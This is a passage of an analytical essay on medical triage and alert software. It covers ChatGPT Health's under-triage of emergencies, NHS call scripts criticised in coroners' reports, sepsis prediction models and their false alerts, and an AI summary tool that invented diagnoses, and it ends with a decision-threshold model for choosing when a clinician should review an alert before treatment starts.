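An earlier trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), found a much larger effect by changing more than the order. Radiographers read each X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though only 49 patients had cancer. The quick human review helped because the next step was ready for the patient. When the radiographers and local radiologists disagreed, expert reviewers sided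 equally often with each, so the faster reading did not obviously reduce accuracy.

### What studies of primary-care triage have measured

Hospitals can measure delay by counting the hours until someone reports an X-ray, but in general practice researchers have mostly measured whether a tool's grade agrees with a clinician's. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, the systematic review that gives a range for under-triage of 2 to 17.2 per cent, found only four prospective studies with real patients. They took place in Finland, Canada, the United States and the Netherlands, and all tested rule-based tools or decision trees. The search also covered machine-learning and generative systems, but no prospective studies of them qualified.

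Much of the range comes from differences in definition. The 17.2 per cent comes from the Finnish study, in which the tool gave 151 of 877 patients a lower grade than a nurse did. The same study classed 97.6 per cent of grades as safe, because it counted a low grade as unsafe only if the nurse thought the case urgent and the tool did not. Twenty-one patients met that definition, and a case-by-case review of 21 critical assessments found no compromised safety. The 2 per cent comes from the Canadian study, which used the stricter definition tied to harm and found too low a grade in 9 of 581 patients. Nearly half of the 581 were in emergency departments.

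The Dutch researchers had 4,456 respondents but could compare the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them. The app under-triaged 14 of these, none with life-threatening symptoms. The reviewers pooled the three studies and estimated under-triage at 5 per cent, with a confidence interval from 0 to 92 per cent. That interval is too wide to show how common under-triage is, and the reviewers treat the estimate as exploratory.

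None of the four studies assessed adverse events or followed patients over a long period, so the absence of reported serious harm is weak evidence of safety. When the automated system gave a patient a lower urgency grade than the nurse did, the patient might have waited an hour longer, a week longer or no longer at all, depending on how the practice handled its queue. The length of any delay cannot be determined from agreement rates.

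The AI TRIAGE IMPACT study should come closer to measuring delay directly. According to its entry in the public ISRCTN trial register, *AI triage in general practice* (2024), researchers planned to randomise 40 English practices that already used Patchs, an online consultation system. Half would switch on a feature that flags urgent and emergency requests based on the patient's words and, in an emergency, tells the patient to go to hospital. The other half would wait a year before switching it on. The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that practices complete late, in a sample of at least 2,928.

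Practice staff decide which requests were urgent, so the count includes urgent requests that the software missed. This is a strength, but the main outcome combines them with the requests it caught, so the overall share of late requests could fall while missed patients waited longer, as in the one-reader queue. The researchers also plan to measure the software's accuracy, which should let them look at the missed requests separately. Any practice in the waiting group could ask for the feature early, which could weaken the comparison. The study was due to finish on 30 April 2026, and in May its register entry still listed no results.

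### The test of ChatGPT Health

A consumer chatbot does not put patients in a queue for a clinician to review. If it tells a patient to see a doctor within two days, nobody reviews the case until the patient seeks help. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a language-model service that gives such advice, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published an independent test of it the next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

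Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three doctors had set the correct levels in advance.

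For clear emergencies, the chatbot chose the emergency department in 48.4 per cent of responses and a lower grade in 51.6 per cent, which is the under-triage rate. It did much better with intermediate cases, but over-triaged 64.8 per cent of cases that needed only care at home.

The 51.6 per cent figure represents 33 errors in 64 responses to only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The responses often mentioned the warning sign, a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses. Including those would lower the rate to 17 per cent. Neither percentage is an estimate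 of how often the chatbot fails real patients with emergencies, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The asthma finding is still worrying because a worsening attack is a common way for an emergency to begin.

Adding test results and other findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 per cent but did not help in every scenario. All five errors on ketoacidosis occurred in the version that included blood results, and some of those responses described parts of the results as reassuring. In a scenario about a 27-year-old who had thought of taking an overdose, the chatbot displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, but in none when the vignette also included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the danger.

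The main objection is that the test forced a choice between four letters. People who ask a chatbot about their breathing don't usually demand a single letter in reply, and an open answer can say what to do if things get worse. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier attempt to repeat the test with other models. When GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models had to answer the asthma emergency with a letter, they chose emergency care in at most 24 per cent of attempts. When they could answer freely, they recommended it every time. Two of Anthropic's Claude models showed no such gap.

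In the researchers' newer experiments with three small open models, free text improved accuracy in one and lowered it in the other two, though one of those falls could easily be chance. From the models' internal activity, the researchers could tell whether a case was an emergency equally well in both formats while the model was processing the description, but less well when it selected a letter. So some of the failure probably arises when a model converts its reading of the case into one of the permitted answers. None of this work tested ChatGPT Health, so it is unknown how much of the 51.6 per cent comes from the format.

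The objection is a good one for a chatbot that talks to patients, but much weaker for a language model inside a triage pathway. A booking system can't place a patient in a queue from a written explanation alone, so the model, or a program that runs after it, has to select a category. A model that describes an asthma attack correctly but selects "24 to 48 hours" would still send that patient to the wrong queue. Ramaswamy and colleagues separately defend their result by arguing that real users tend to leave out symptoms that tidy vignettes include.

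Newer chatbots still under-triage some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk responses from each chatbot, the grade was too low in 4 from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. The test of ChatGPT Health used different questions, so we can't tell from these rates whether chatbots have improved since then.

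### When the script is at fault

Vignettes test a tool on a complete description, but on a real emergency call the description depends on what the call handler asks and what a frightened caller understands. When an inquest in England reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must report it to whoever could act on it. Several recent reports concern the rule-based scripts that call handlers follow. These scripts sort calls into categories by urgency. Category 1 is the most urgent, followed by Category 2.

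*Roman Barr* (Lee, 2026) describes the death of a 22-year-old man from an asthma attack in December 2023. During the first call, his lips were bluish. The call handler, following the NHS Pathways script, asked whether he was "a deathly colour", and his father did not understand the question. The father had explained that his son had a darker skin tone, but the call handler did not ask whether the lips were blue or grey. The call was assigned to Category 2, and no ambulance was free for several hours. His family drove him towards the hospital, and his heart stopped on the way. The coroner found that clearer wording would probably have put him in Category 1, with an ambulance in about ten minutes even at a busy time, and that an earlier ambulance would probably have saved him.

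NHS England (2026) replied in April that it had revised this question in November 2020 to work better for darker skin, and had added training on skin colour in 2021. Both changes came before the call. It seems fairer to blame the question than the handler for not probing, even though the handler's screen also shows supporting text to help with follow-up questions. A script exists so that people without clinical training need not work out which sign matters, and this question depended on the caller guessing what it meant.

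In June 2025, after feedback on the case, NHS England instead changed the rule so that a patient with asthma and severe breathing difficulty qualifies for Category 1 with either an altered mental state or the appearance of shock. This should help when the call handler gets an answer to only one of the two questions, but not when the patient's only sign in the script is a colour that the caller fails to recognise.

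A second report, *Theo Tuikubulau* (Wiltshire, 2026), concerns the rule that turns a caller's answer into a priority category. It examines calls about a three-year-old boy who died of sepsis in July 2022. His mother said that his lips had turned a little blue and that he was fighting for every breath. The local 999 service used a commercial script, MPDS, which ranked this as Category 1, but the 111 service used NHS Pathways, which ranked it as Category 2. NHS England confirmed that NHS Pathways did not ask about blue skin or lips, and that a parent mentioning them did not trigger the higher category. A child's priority could therefore depend on which number the parent dialled. The jury found that missed opportunities for earlier treatment contributed to the boy's death, but the report does not attribute the death to the difference between the scripts.

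The third report, *Kenneth Cully* (Harris, 2026), describes an 82-year-old man on blood-thinning medicine who rang 999 in September 2025 because he could not stop his foot bleeding. The call went into Category 2, and the crew arrived after an hour and twenty minutes to find him dead. The coroner did not find that a higher category would have saved him. Yorkshire Ambulance Service has since moved to NHS Pathways, which, she heard, does not ask whether a bleed is under control, and her warning is about the risk to future callers. The missing question played no part in his death, because the service handling his call used a different script at the time.

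Each of these faults has an obvious repair, such as a clearer question or a higher category for a dangerous answer. But the repairs can delay other patients, and inquests are poorly placed to weigh that delay because they look at one patient at a time. In the one-reader queue, raising the flagged share from 20 to 50 per cent lengthened the wait for flagged and unflagged cases. Ambulances are also limited, so a broader Category 1 means more patients competing for the same crews. If designers can find a more precise question, it is therefore better than lowering the threshold for everyone.

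### When people or capacity are at fault

Some of the worst delays happen where no software has ranked the patient. Digital Health News' *Patient died after GP surgery took three days to respond to email* (2024) reports that Allan Hamilton emailed his GP practice in November 2023 about difficulty breathing. The practice replied three days later to ask whether he still needed an appointment, and he was found dead at home two days after that. The coroner said that the practice had no system for tracking such emails and no clear way to triage them, and that prompt attention would probably have prevented his death at that time. The company that runs the practice questioned the accuracy of parts of her report. If her account is right, even a simple program that flagged the word "breathing" might have helped him, provided someone was responsible for responding to its alerts.

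*Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes a human error in ranking a request. A patient with a history of skin cancer had already received a non-urgent referral when the problem got worse. The patient sent a second online request, which described signs of a more aggressive cancer but did not repeat the history. Administrative staff ranked it as routine because they assumed that a hospital was already following the patient up. A GP recognised the danger two weeks later, and the patient needed complex surgery. A local investigator blamed the error partly on the form's questions and the way the system displayed the patient's history and earlier requests.

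NHS England and a London coroner disagreed about how much a triage script should leave to staff. Muluembet Yohanes, who had recently had neurosurgery, died in February 2025 after a call about vomiting. The coroner was concerned that the script had no route for neurosurgery and no question about the advice surgeons give on discharge. In August, NHS England (2026) declined to add a prompt for neurosurgery, arguing that a script can't cover every operation and should screen for symptoms such as confusion or drowsiness. Handlers must pass complex calls to a clinician, and patients who have a care plan or have recently left hospital have a separate route.

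The argument about length is sound, since every added question delays all callers, including those who need an ambulance immediately. But the safeguard requires someone without clinical training to notice that an operation matters, perhaps when the caller has not mentioned it. Some routes ask about surgery in the past seven days, but a call can end before that question, and a patient whose operation was ten days ago would truthfully answer no. NHS England is now reviewing the training and the separate route for this reason. In this case the script recommended that a clinician speak to her within two hours, so any further failure may have occurred after the software made its recommendation.

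A correct category also achieves little when nobody is free to respond. No ambulance was immediately available for Roman Barr or Kenneth Cully. In general practice, HSSIB found surgeries that capped daily online requests because they could not read them all safely. Some reached the cap within minutes of opening. Patients who try to submit a request after that are given no priority and do not appear in waiting-time figures. Staff told HSSIB that they worried about the unknown risk in requests they had not yet opened. A cap reduces the number of unopened requests, but some of the risk remains with the patients who could not submit one.

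### What case reports say about frequency

Coroners' reports are good evidence that a fault exists. NHS England accepted that the two scripts rank blue lips differently, and establishing that doesn't require a larger sample. But the reports provide almost no evidence of how often such faults kill people, because each one follows a death that led to an inquest, and coroners write only if they see a continuing risk. Calls in which the same question worked properly leave no comparable record.

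NHS Pathways supports more than 2.5 million assessments a month, or about 30 million a year. The handful of known deaths is not a full count, so comparing it with that total cannot show that the system is extremely safe. HSSIB found few formal reports of harm from online consultation, but staff in the practices it visited described incidents that had caused or nearly caused harm, and acknowledged that they did not always report them. A family may also never learn that another category would have brought help sooner. To estimate a rate, researchers have to start from all the calls or a random sample and find out what happened to the patients, as Sexton and colleagues did when they linked NHS 111 calls to emergency attendances.

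### Who is ranked too low

An overall error rate can also hide a higher error rate in one group of patients. Suppose the software in the one-reader queue catches 90 per cent of urgent cases in one group and 80 per cent in another. With 20 per cent of cases flagged, urgent patients wait an average of 15 minutes in the first group and 20 in the second. The averages differ by only five minutes, but the share of urgent patients left in the slow queue, where the average wait is an hour, is twice as high in the second group.

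Such a gap can arise when a question about colour is harder to answer for darker skin, as in Roman Barr's case. It can also arise from language. HSSIB heard that some patients struggle to describe symptoms in writing, and that developers disagree about automatic translation because a wrong translation could be dangerous. Software that ranks free text can only use what the patient manages to write, so two people with the same illness may end up in different queues.

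Few studies have measured these gaps in primary care. None of the four studies in the systematic review compared triage accuracy between groups of patients. The Finnish study collected no demographic data, while the Canadian and American studies had enough data to make the comparison but did not. AI TRIAGE IMPACT, however, plans to examine whether its software works fairly for different patients.

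In the ChatGPT Health test, the chatbot under-triaged 17.0 per cent of Black patients and 14.3 per cent of white patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues report no significant effect of race, but the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. In the ketoacidosis vignette with blood results, the chatbot under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. A service would need many more urgent cases from each group to rule out a serious gap.

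## Treatment or referral started by a wrong alert

Grading a patient too low delays their care, but a program that grades a patient too high may lead staff to give a drug the patient doesn't need or record a disease the patient doesn't have. An alert leads to treatment because a hospital or practice has decided in advance what should follow it, and sometimes the first steps come before any doctor has thought about the patient.

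### From alert to treatment

The most direct arrangement is a standing order, which senior doctors sign in advance so that nurses can carry out set steps for any patient who meets its criteria. A standing order for sepsis might allow a nurse to take blood, start a drip and, in some hospitals, give the first antibiotic. An order set, a ready-made list of tests and drugs that opens with the alert, leaves more to the doctor because nothing happens until a clinician signs it. But the usual items are often already ticked, one signature can cover a dozen items, and the person signing may be on another ward.

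For strokes and heart attacks, software can page a whole team at once. Outside hospital, a program can add a patient to another service's list because of a code in the patient's record. That service then invites the patient or accepts a referral without checking the code.

| Arrangement | What can happen before a doctor judges the case | Step after which cancelling no longer removes the harm |
|---|---|---|
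| Standing order | A nurse takes blood, starts fluids or gives a drug | The injection, or enough fluid to strain the heart or lungs |
| Pre-filled order set | Software selects the tests and drugs, and a clinician signs for all of them | The first dose, or the scan |
| Automatic team activation | Specialists leave other work or travel in from home | For this patient, a blood-thinning drug or the puncture of an artery; for other patients, the team's departure |
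| Automatic invitation or referral | A letter goes out, or the patient joins a list | The patient acts on the letter, or another service copies the diagnosis |

Blood tests do the patient little harm, so they are a sensible first step. Intravenous fluid is harder to classify because staff can stop a drip at any moment, but in someone with a weak heart the fluid already given may collect in the lungs.

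A wrong alert can also point staff to the wrong illness. Suppose a 71-year-old man is drowsy and has low blood pressure the night after a hip operation. Those two signs are enough to set off some sepsis alerts. If he has an infection, he needs antibiotics and fluids; if he has had too much morphine, he needs the antidote; and if he is bleeding, he needs blood and a surgeon. If he has no infection, the nurse can still cancel the antibiotic at the bedside, but can't recover the half hour that staff spent treating him for the wrong illness.

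### How often sepsis alerts are wrong

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model, a regression formula, scored every patient every 15 minutes. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It also raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

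Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 183 involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have sped up antibiotics in at most one flagged stay in 38.

Epic disputed the findings. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's reliance on billing codes was imprecise. Timing matters because the first model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected an infection could raise the score by prescribing them. An alert at that point may count as correct but give the doctor no new information.

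Epic released a second version in 2022, a machine-learning model built from many decision trees. Each hospital can tune it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems. It outperformed the original at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

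The new model's alerts are still usually wrong. At a cut-off that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value ranged from 13 to 26 per cent across sites. If a hospital started antibiotics on the alert alone, it would treat roughly three to seven patients without sepsis for each patient with it, although some of those without sepsis would have another infection that needed antibiotics.

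The cut-off needed to catch 60 per cent of cases varied widely between sites. It was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied a neighbouring hospital's cut-off could therefore miss many more patients than it expected, or send its nurses far too many alerts.

The 60 per cent figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available. Wong and colleagues left them out because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there. That count is harsh, because many patients who are so ill on arrival would get a doctor's attention without the software.

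When a model is already in use, its alerts can change the outcomes used to measure its accuracy. The study counted a patient as having sepsis if they had signs of organ damage and clinicians had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. Suppose the model wrongly alerts for a patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason, and a doctor responds by taking a culture and giving two doses of antibiotics. The patient now meets the definition, so the wrong alert is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which is reassuring, but the old version had already been sending alerts at all four sites and could have had the same effect.

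The share of alerts that are false also depends on whether an alert means a flagged hospital stay or a single high score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the second version, 14.5 per cent of flagged stays involved sepsis. Of the individual scores above the cut-off, only about 4 per cent were right, or some 24 false alerts for each true one. The per-stay figure suits a decision made once per stay, such as adding a patient to a watch list. The per-score figure is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score sent a message, and it would be the one to use if every high score could start a standing order.

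However, the correct alerts often came early. The typical one preceded the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis by 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, which is much longer than any bedside check would take. But Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether patients did better as a result.

### TREWS and the prompt reply

TREWS, another machine-learning system, prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert on a page in the patient's record, and it learns from clinicians' behaviour over time. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts from 469,419 visits and stays at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of the alerts, 53 per cent of them within an hour and 73 per cent within three. They confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the evaluated alerts. A standing order to treat every alert would also have started treatment in the other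 62 per cent, where clinicians did not confirm sepsis.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, summarises a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

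Comparing this study with the Epic results can't show that one alert saves lives and the other doesn't, because the two studies measured different things. The Michigan researchers measured how well a score identifies patients with sepsis. Adams and colleagues had no comparison group without alerts. They studied patients with sepsis who had all set off an alert, and compared those whose clinicians responded quickly with those whose clinicians did not.

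Nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly either. They probably confirm obvious cases first, and patients with less obvious illness may be more likely to die anyway, as in the studies of antibiotic timing. Slow replies may also come from overstretched wards, where other care is slow too. Some differences could work the other way, since staff may treat a collapsing patient first and fill in the form later. Adjustment removes only the differences that the hospital recorded. The result is consistent with prompt replies helping, and it gives no reason to skip them.

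### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested a much simpler, rule-based alert in five Saudi hospitals. It looked for fast breathing, low blood pressure and a changed mental state. If a patient showed two of the three within 12 hours, the program alerted the nurse and the doctor, and the hospital expected them to acknowledge the alert and consider what to do, as NEJM Journal Watch describes. Groups of wards switched the alerts on in random order, and each ward ran the same program silently until its turn.

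Of 60,055 patients, 3.2 per cent died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts and 3.1 per cent when they could not, but after adjustment the risk of death was 15 per cent lower with visible alerts (confidence interval 7 to 23 per cent). Critical Care Reviews sets out the full results, which show why the two comparisons differ. Every ward began without visible alerts and ended with them, so patients with visible alerts were admitted later on average. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the Covid-19 pandemic began a few months in. Of the patients with visible alerts, 11.8 per cent had Covid-19 on admission, against 5.2 per cent of the others. The adjusted analysis allows for changes over time by using data from the same period for wards that had switched to visible alerts and wards that had not.

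This method is legitimate, and the researchers specified it in advance. But the entire benefit comes from the adjustment, so it depends on whether the model accounted correctly for the pandemic.

If the adjusted result is right, the alerts prevented one death for every 206 patients screened, which is a large effect for such a crude rule. But the adjusted results for other outcomes imply roughly one extra patient starting dialysis for every 145 screened, and one extra *Clostridioides difficile* infection for every 700. A reader who accepts the model's estimate for deaths has little reason to reject its estimate for dialysis. More intensive treatment or Covid-19 could have caused some of the extra kidney failure. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest also rose, from 0.6 to 1.0 per cent of patients, which is hard to reconcile with fewer deaths.

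The alert increased antibiotic use only modestly. Among patients who met its criteria, 80.8 per cent started a new antibiotic during their ward stay when staff could see the alert, compared with 72.2 per cent when they could not, so doctors were already treating most of these patients. Across everyone screened, the average number of days without antibiotics hardly differed, and new infections with drug-resistant bacteria became slightly less common. By contrast, the share of flagged patients who received intravenous fluids within 12 hours roughly doubled, from 6.8 to 14.4 per cent.

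*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* also covers two smaller randomised trials in emergency departments, which mainly measured how quickly patients were treated. In the first, a sepsis flag appeared in the record and the system automatically notified a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. If each hour of delay adds about 0.4 percentage points to mortality, that gain seems too large to be explained by treating patients 42 minutes sooner, so chance or generally better care may have contributed. In the second trial, in Thailand, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent, though the median wait fell by only four minutes.

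Both sets of results describe patients who had sepsis. A patient who received antibiotics because of a false alert would not appear in them, so the results show the benefit of the alerts but not any harm from false ones.

Scott and colleagues tested alerts for septic shock that combined two machine-learning models, and their trial did not find even a gain in speed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, reports that 39.0 per cent of patients in one group and 38.9 per cent in the other met the trial's measure of early treatment, with no material effect on the time to antibiotics. An alert doesn't speed up treatment if staff ignore it or would have acted just as soon without it.

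Pooled results look better. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19 per cent lower risk of death with alerts. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* found a 29 per cent reduction, but only 6 of its 36 studies were randomised, and its analysis used the non-randomised results as the starting point for interpreting the randomised ones.

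Studies that compare a hospital before and after it adopts a sepsis alert can show lower mortality even if nobody benefits. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 20 die. An alert then leads doctors to diagnose 25 more patients with mild illness, all of whom would have recovered anyway. The number of deaths is still 20, but there are now 125 patients, so mortality falls from 20 to 16 per cent. That is a relative reduction of 20 per cent, almost exactly the pooled figure for emergency departments. The real effect of alerts is probably not zero, but in this example the alert would look successful only because 25 more patients were treated unnecessarily.

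In all of these trials, the alert went to clinicians, who then decided what to do, so the results don't necessarily apply to a pathway that gives the drug before a clinician has reviewed the case.

### Strokes and heart attacks

Some strokes are caused by a clot in a large artery to the brain, and specialists can often pull the clot out through a tube if they start soon enough. Software can check a scan of the arteries within minutes and send an alert with the images to the stroke team's phones, often before a radiologist has opened the scan. In a randomised trial at four Houston stroke centres, published in 2023, such alerts shortened the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by about 11 minutes. The comparison covered only patients who had the procedure, so, like the emergency-department trials in sepsis, it did not measure the effect on patients with false alerts.

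For a suspected heart attack, the program reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Many ECG machines print an automatic interpretation, and in some places an ambulance crew can use it, before the patient reaches the hospital, to call in the team that opens blocked arteries. A randomised trial in Taiwan tested newer software that reads the tracing with a neural network, and reported a saving about as large as the one in Houston.

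False activations of heart attack teams were common long before hospitals used neural networks. US hospitals have reported rates from about one in seven to more than one in three. They define false activation differently, since a patient may have a real heart problem but no blocked artery to open. In many of these cases, a doctor had activated the team after reading the ECG, so human review doesn't eliminate false activations.

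The consequences of a false activation depend on what the alert is allowed to start. Suppose a stroke centre scans 1,000 patients a year, 100 of whom have a blocked large artery, and uses software with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent. The software sends 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones. If each false alert only makes a specialist look at a scan for two minutes, the false alerts take three hours a year. If each one calls in five people who lose 45 minutes each, they take nearly 340 hours of staff time, some of which other patients needed.

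A wrong heart attack alert seldom endangers the patient until the team gives a drug or punctures an artery. After that, calling off the team no longer undoes the mistake. The worst case is probably a tear in the aorta, which can cause chest pain and ECG changes like those of a heart attack. Blood-thinning drugs help most patients with a heart attack but can make the bleeding from a tear fatal.

The software in this example also misses ten patients with a blocked artery. This does them little harm if the radiologist still reads every scan as quickly as before, but it could harm them seriously if staff have come to treat the absence of an alert as a normal result. Older ECG programs have an additional problem, because some blocked arteries never produce the classic pattern these programs look for.

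### Why some false starts are worth having

Waiting for blood tests to confirm that heart muscle is dying would prevent most false heart attack activations, but the tests can take hours to become reliable, and patients with a blocked artery would lose muscle in the meantime. A cardiac team that never assembled for a false alarm would almost certainly assemble too late for some patients. A similar argument applies to septic shock. One unnecessary dose of an antibiotic rarely does serious harm, while untreated septic shock often kills, so it would be unreasonable to withhold the dose until the diagnosis was certain.

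This argument is right, and people who want a clinician to approve every step sometimes underrate it, but it justifies different things in different pathways. When software calls a heart attack team, the specialists spend the next half hour travelling and preparing, so a cardiologist can look at the ECG and the patient and call off a false alarm before treatment begins. A standing order for antibiotics leaves no time for that review, because the alert starts treatment immediately.

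The argument also weakens as the time limit gets longer. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign allows three hours when sepsis is only possible and there is no shock. A ward that sends a nurse and a doctor to the bedside within 20 minutes uses little of that time and spares most wrongly flagged patients unnecessary treatment.

Some direct evidence supports using an alert to summon clinicians instead of starting treatment. Gallo and colleagues, whose study is also included in the review of machine-learning interventions, examined a deterioration score for ward patients. When a patient's score passed a cut-off, a nurse and a doctor met to discuss the patient. Patients just above the cut-off were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need escalated care than those just below it. The two groups should otherwise be nearly alike, so the difference probably comes from the meeting. The result applies only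 to patients near the cut-off, and it concerns deterioration in general, not sepsis.

### The diabetic screening invitation

The case for tolerating false starts doesn't apply when nothing is urgent. In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes, which he didn't have. The next day, at a routine blood test he had already booked, the nurse asked about the diagnosis. They looked through his record together and found a summary generated by an AI tool called Annie. Nolan (2025) describes the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, drawing on interviews and the records.

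The patient had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary that appeared in his record at about that time described chest pain and breathlessness from probable heart disease, and type 2 diabetes with a list of drugs and doses. It did not mention tonsillitis. It gave its source as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City". The address looks like placeholder text, so the tool may have invented a letter or used a sample one. Anima Health, which makes the tool, did not answer Nolan's questions.

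Dr Matthew Noble, who spoke for the NHS, said a medical summariser noticed the mistake in the summary and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Summarisers are practice staff who condense incoming letters into the patient's record, and many have no clinical training. Noble called it a one-off human error and said the tool only suggests codes and a summary, which a human must review before anyone files or acts on them. He doesn't mention a clinician checking the summary, although Nolan reports that tools registered in Annie's risk class require a clinician to do so.

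If Noble is right, the reviewer spotted the error in time, and the failure came when saving the correction. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are fairly inevitable if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both views can be true. People get distracted, and a practice can plan for this by choosing software that discards a draft unless the reviewer confirms each new diagnosis. The software here apparently allowed someone to save the false version by accident.

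Nolan assumes, but does not establish, that the summary led to the invitation. The assumption is reasonable because England's eye screening service finds patients largely through diagnoses in GP records. Probably no one decided to invite this man in particular.

He came to little harm beyond a worried evening, because he was young, knew he didn't have diabetes and happened to be seeing a nurse the next day. An older patient with several illnesses might have assumed that a doctor had forgotten to tell them about the diagnosis. Cancelling the appointment alone would have left the false diabetes, heart disease and prescriptions in his record, where the next doctor to treat him could have relied on them.

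## Calculating which cases need review first

Calling out a heart attack team is too urgent to wait for a review, but a letter about diabetic eye screening can wait. For the many cases in between, a service can compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of waiting. This calculation builds on a half-century-old rule for when doctors should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

### When to treat an uncertain case

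Suppose a hospital patient may have a serious infection and no further test is available. Treatment spares an infected patient 8 days in hospital on average and costs an uninfected one 2 extra days through side effects. (All these numbers are invented.) Call the benefit B, the harm H and the probability of infection p. Compared with doing nothing, treatment gains pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive when

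p > H ÷ (H + B).

With these numbers, the treatment threshold is 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent. *The threshold model revisited* writes the same rule as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), which shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low threshold and a high one. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it when it is not very likely, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

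The American physicians Pauker and Kassirer described this threshold in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing first, which splits the threshold in two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold and treats without testing above the upper one, so the test is worth doing only between them. A clinician's review of an alert is much like a test, because it takes time and ends in a yes or a no.

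### Adding the reviewer

Let s be the share of wrong treatments that the reviewer stops, and D the benefit that a patient who needs treatment loses by waiting for the review. Assume for now that the reviewer never blocks a treatment the patient needs. The average gain per patient is then

acting first: pB − (1 − p)H

reviewing first: p(B − D) − (1 − p)(1 − s)H.

Acting first is better when pD, the expected loss from waiting, exceeds (1 − p)sH, the expected harm that the reviewer prevents. That happens when

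p > sH ÷ (sH + D).

B drops out because patients who need the treatment get it either way, and the review only makes them wait. The formula closely resembles the upper threshold from 1980, which de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) write out in full in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. The reviewer's s replaces the test's specificity, and D replaces the benefit lost when a test misses ill patients.

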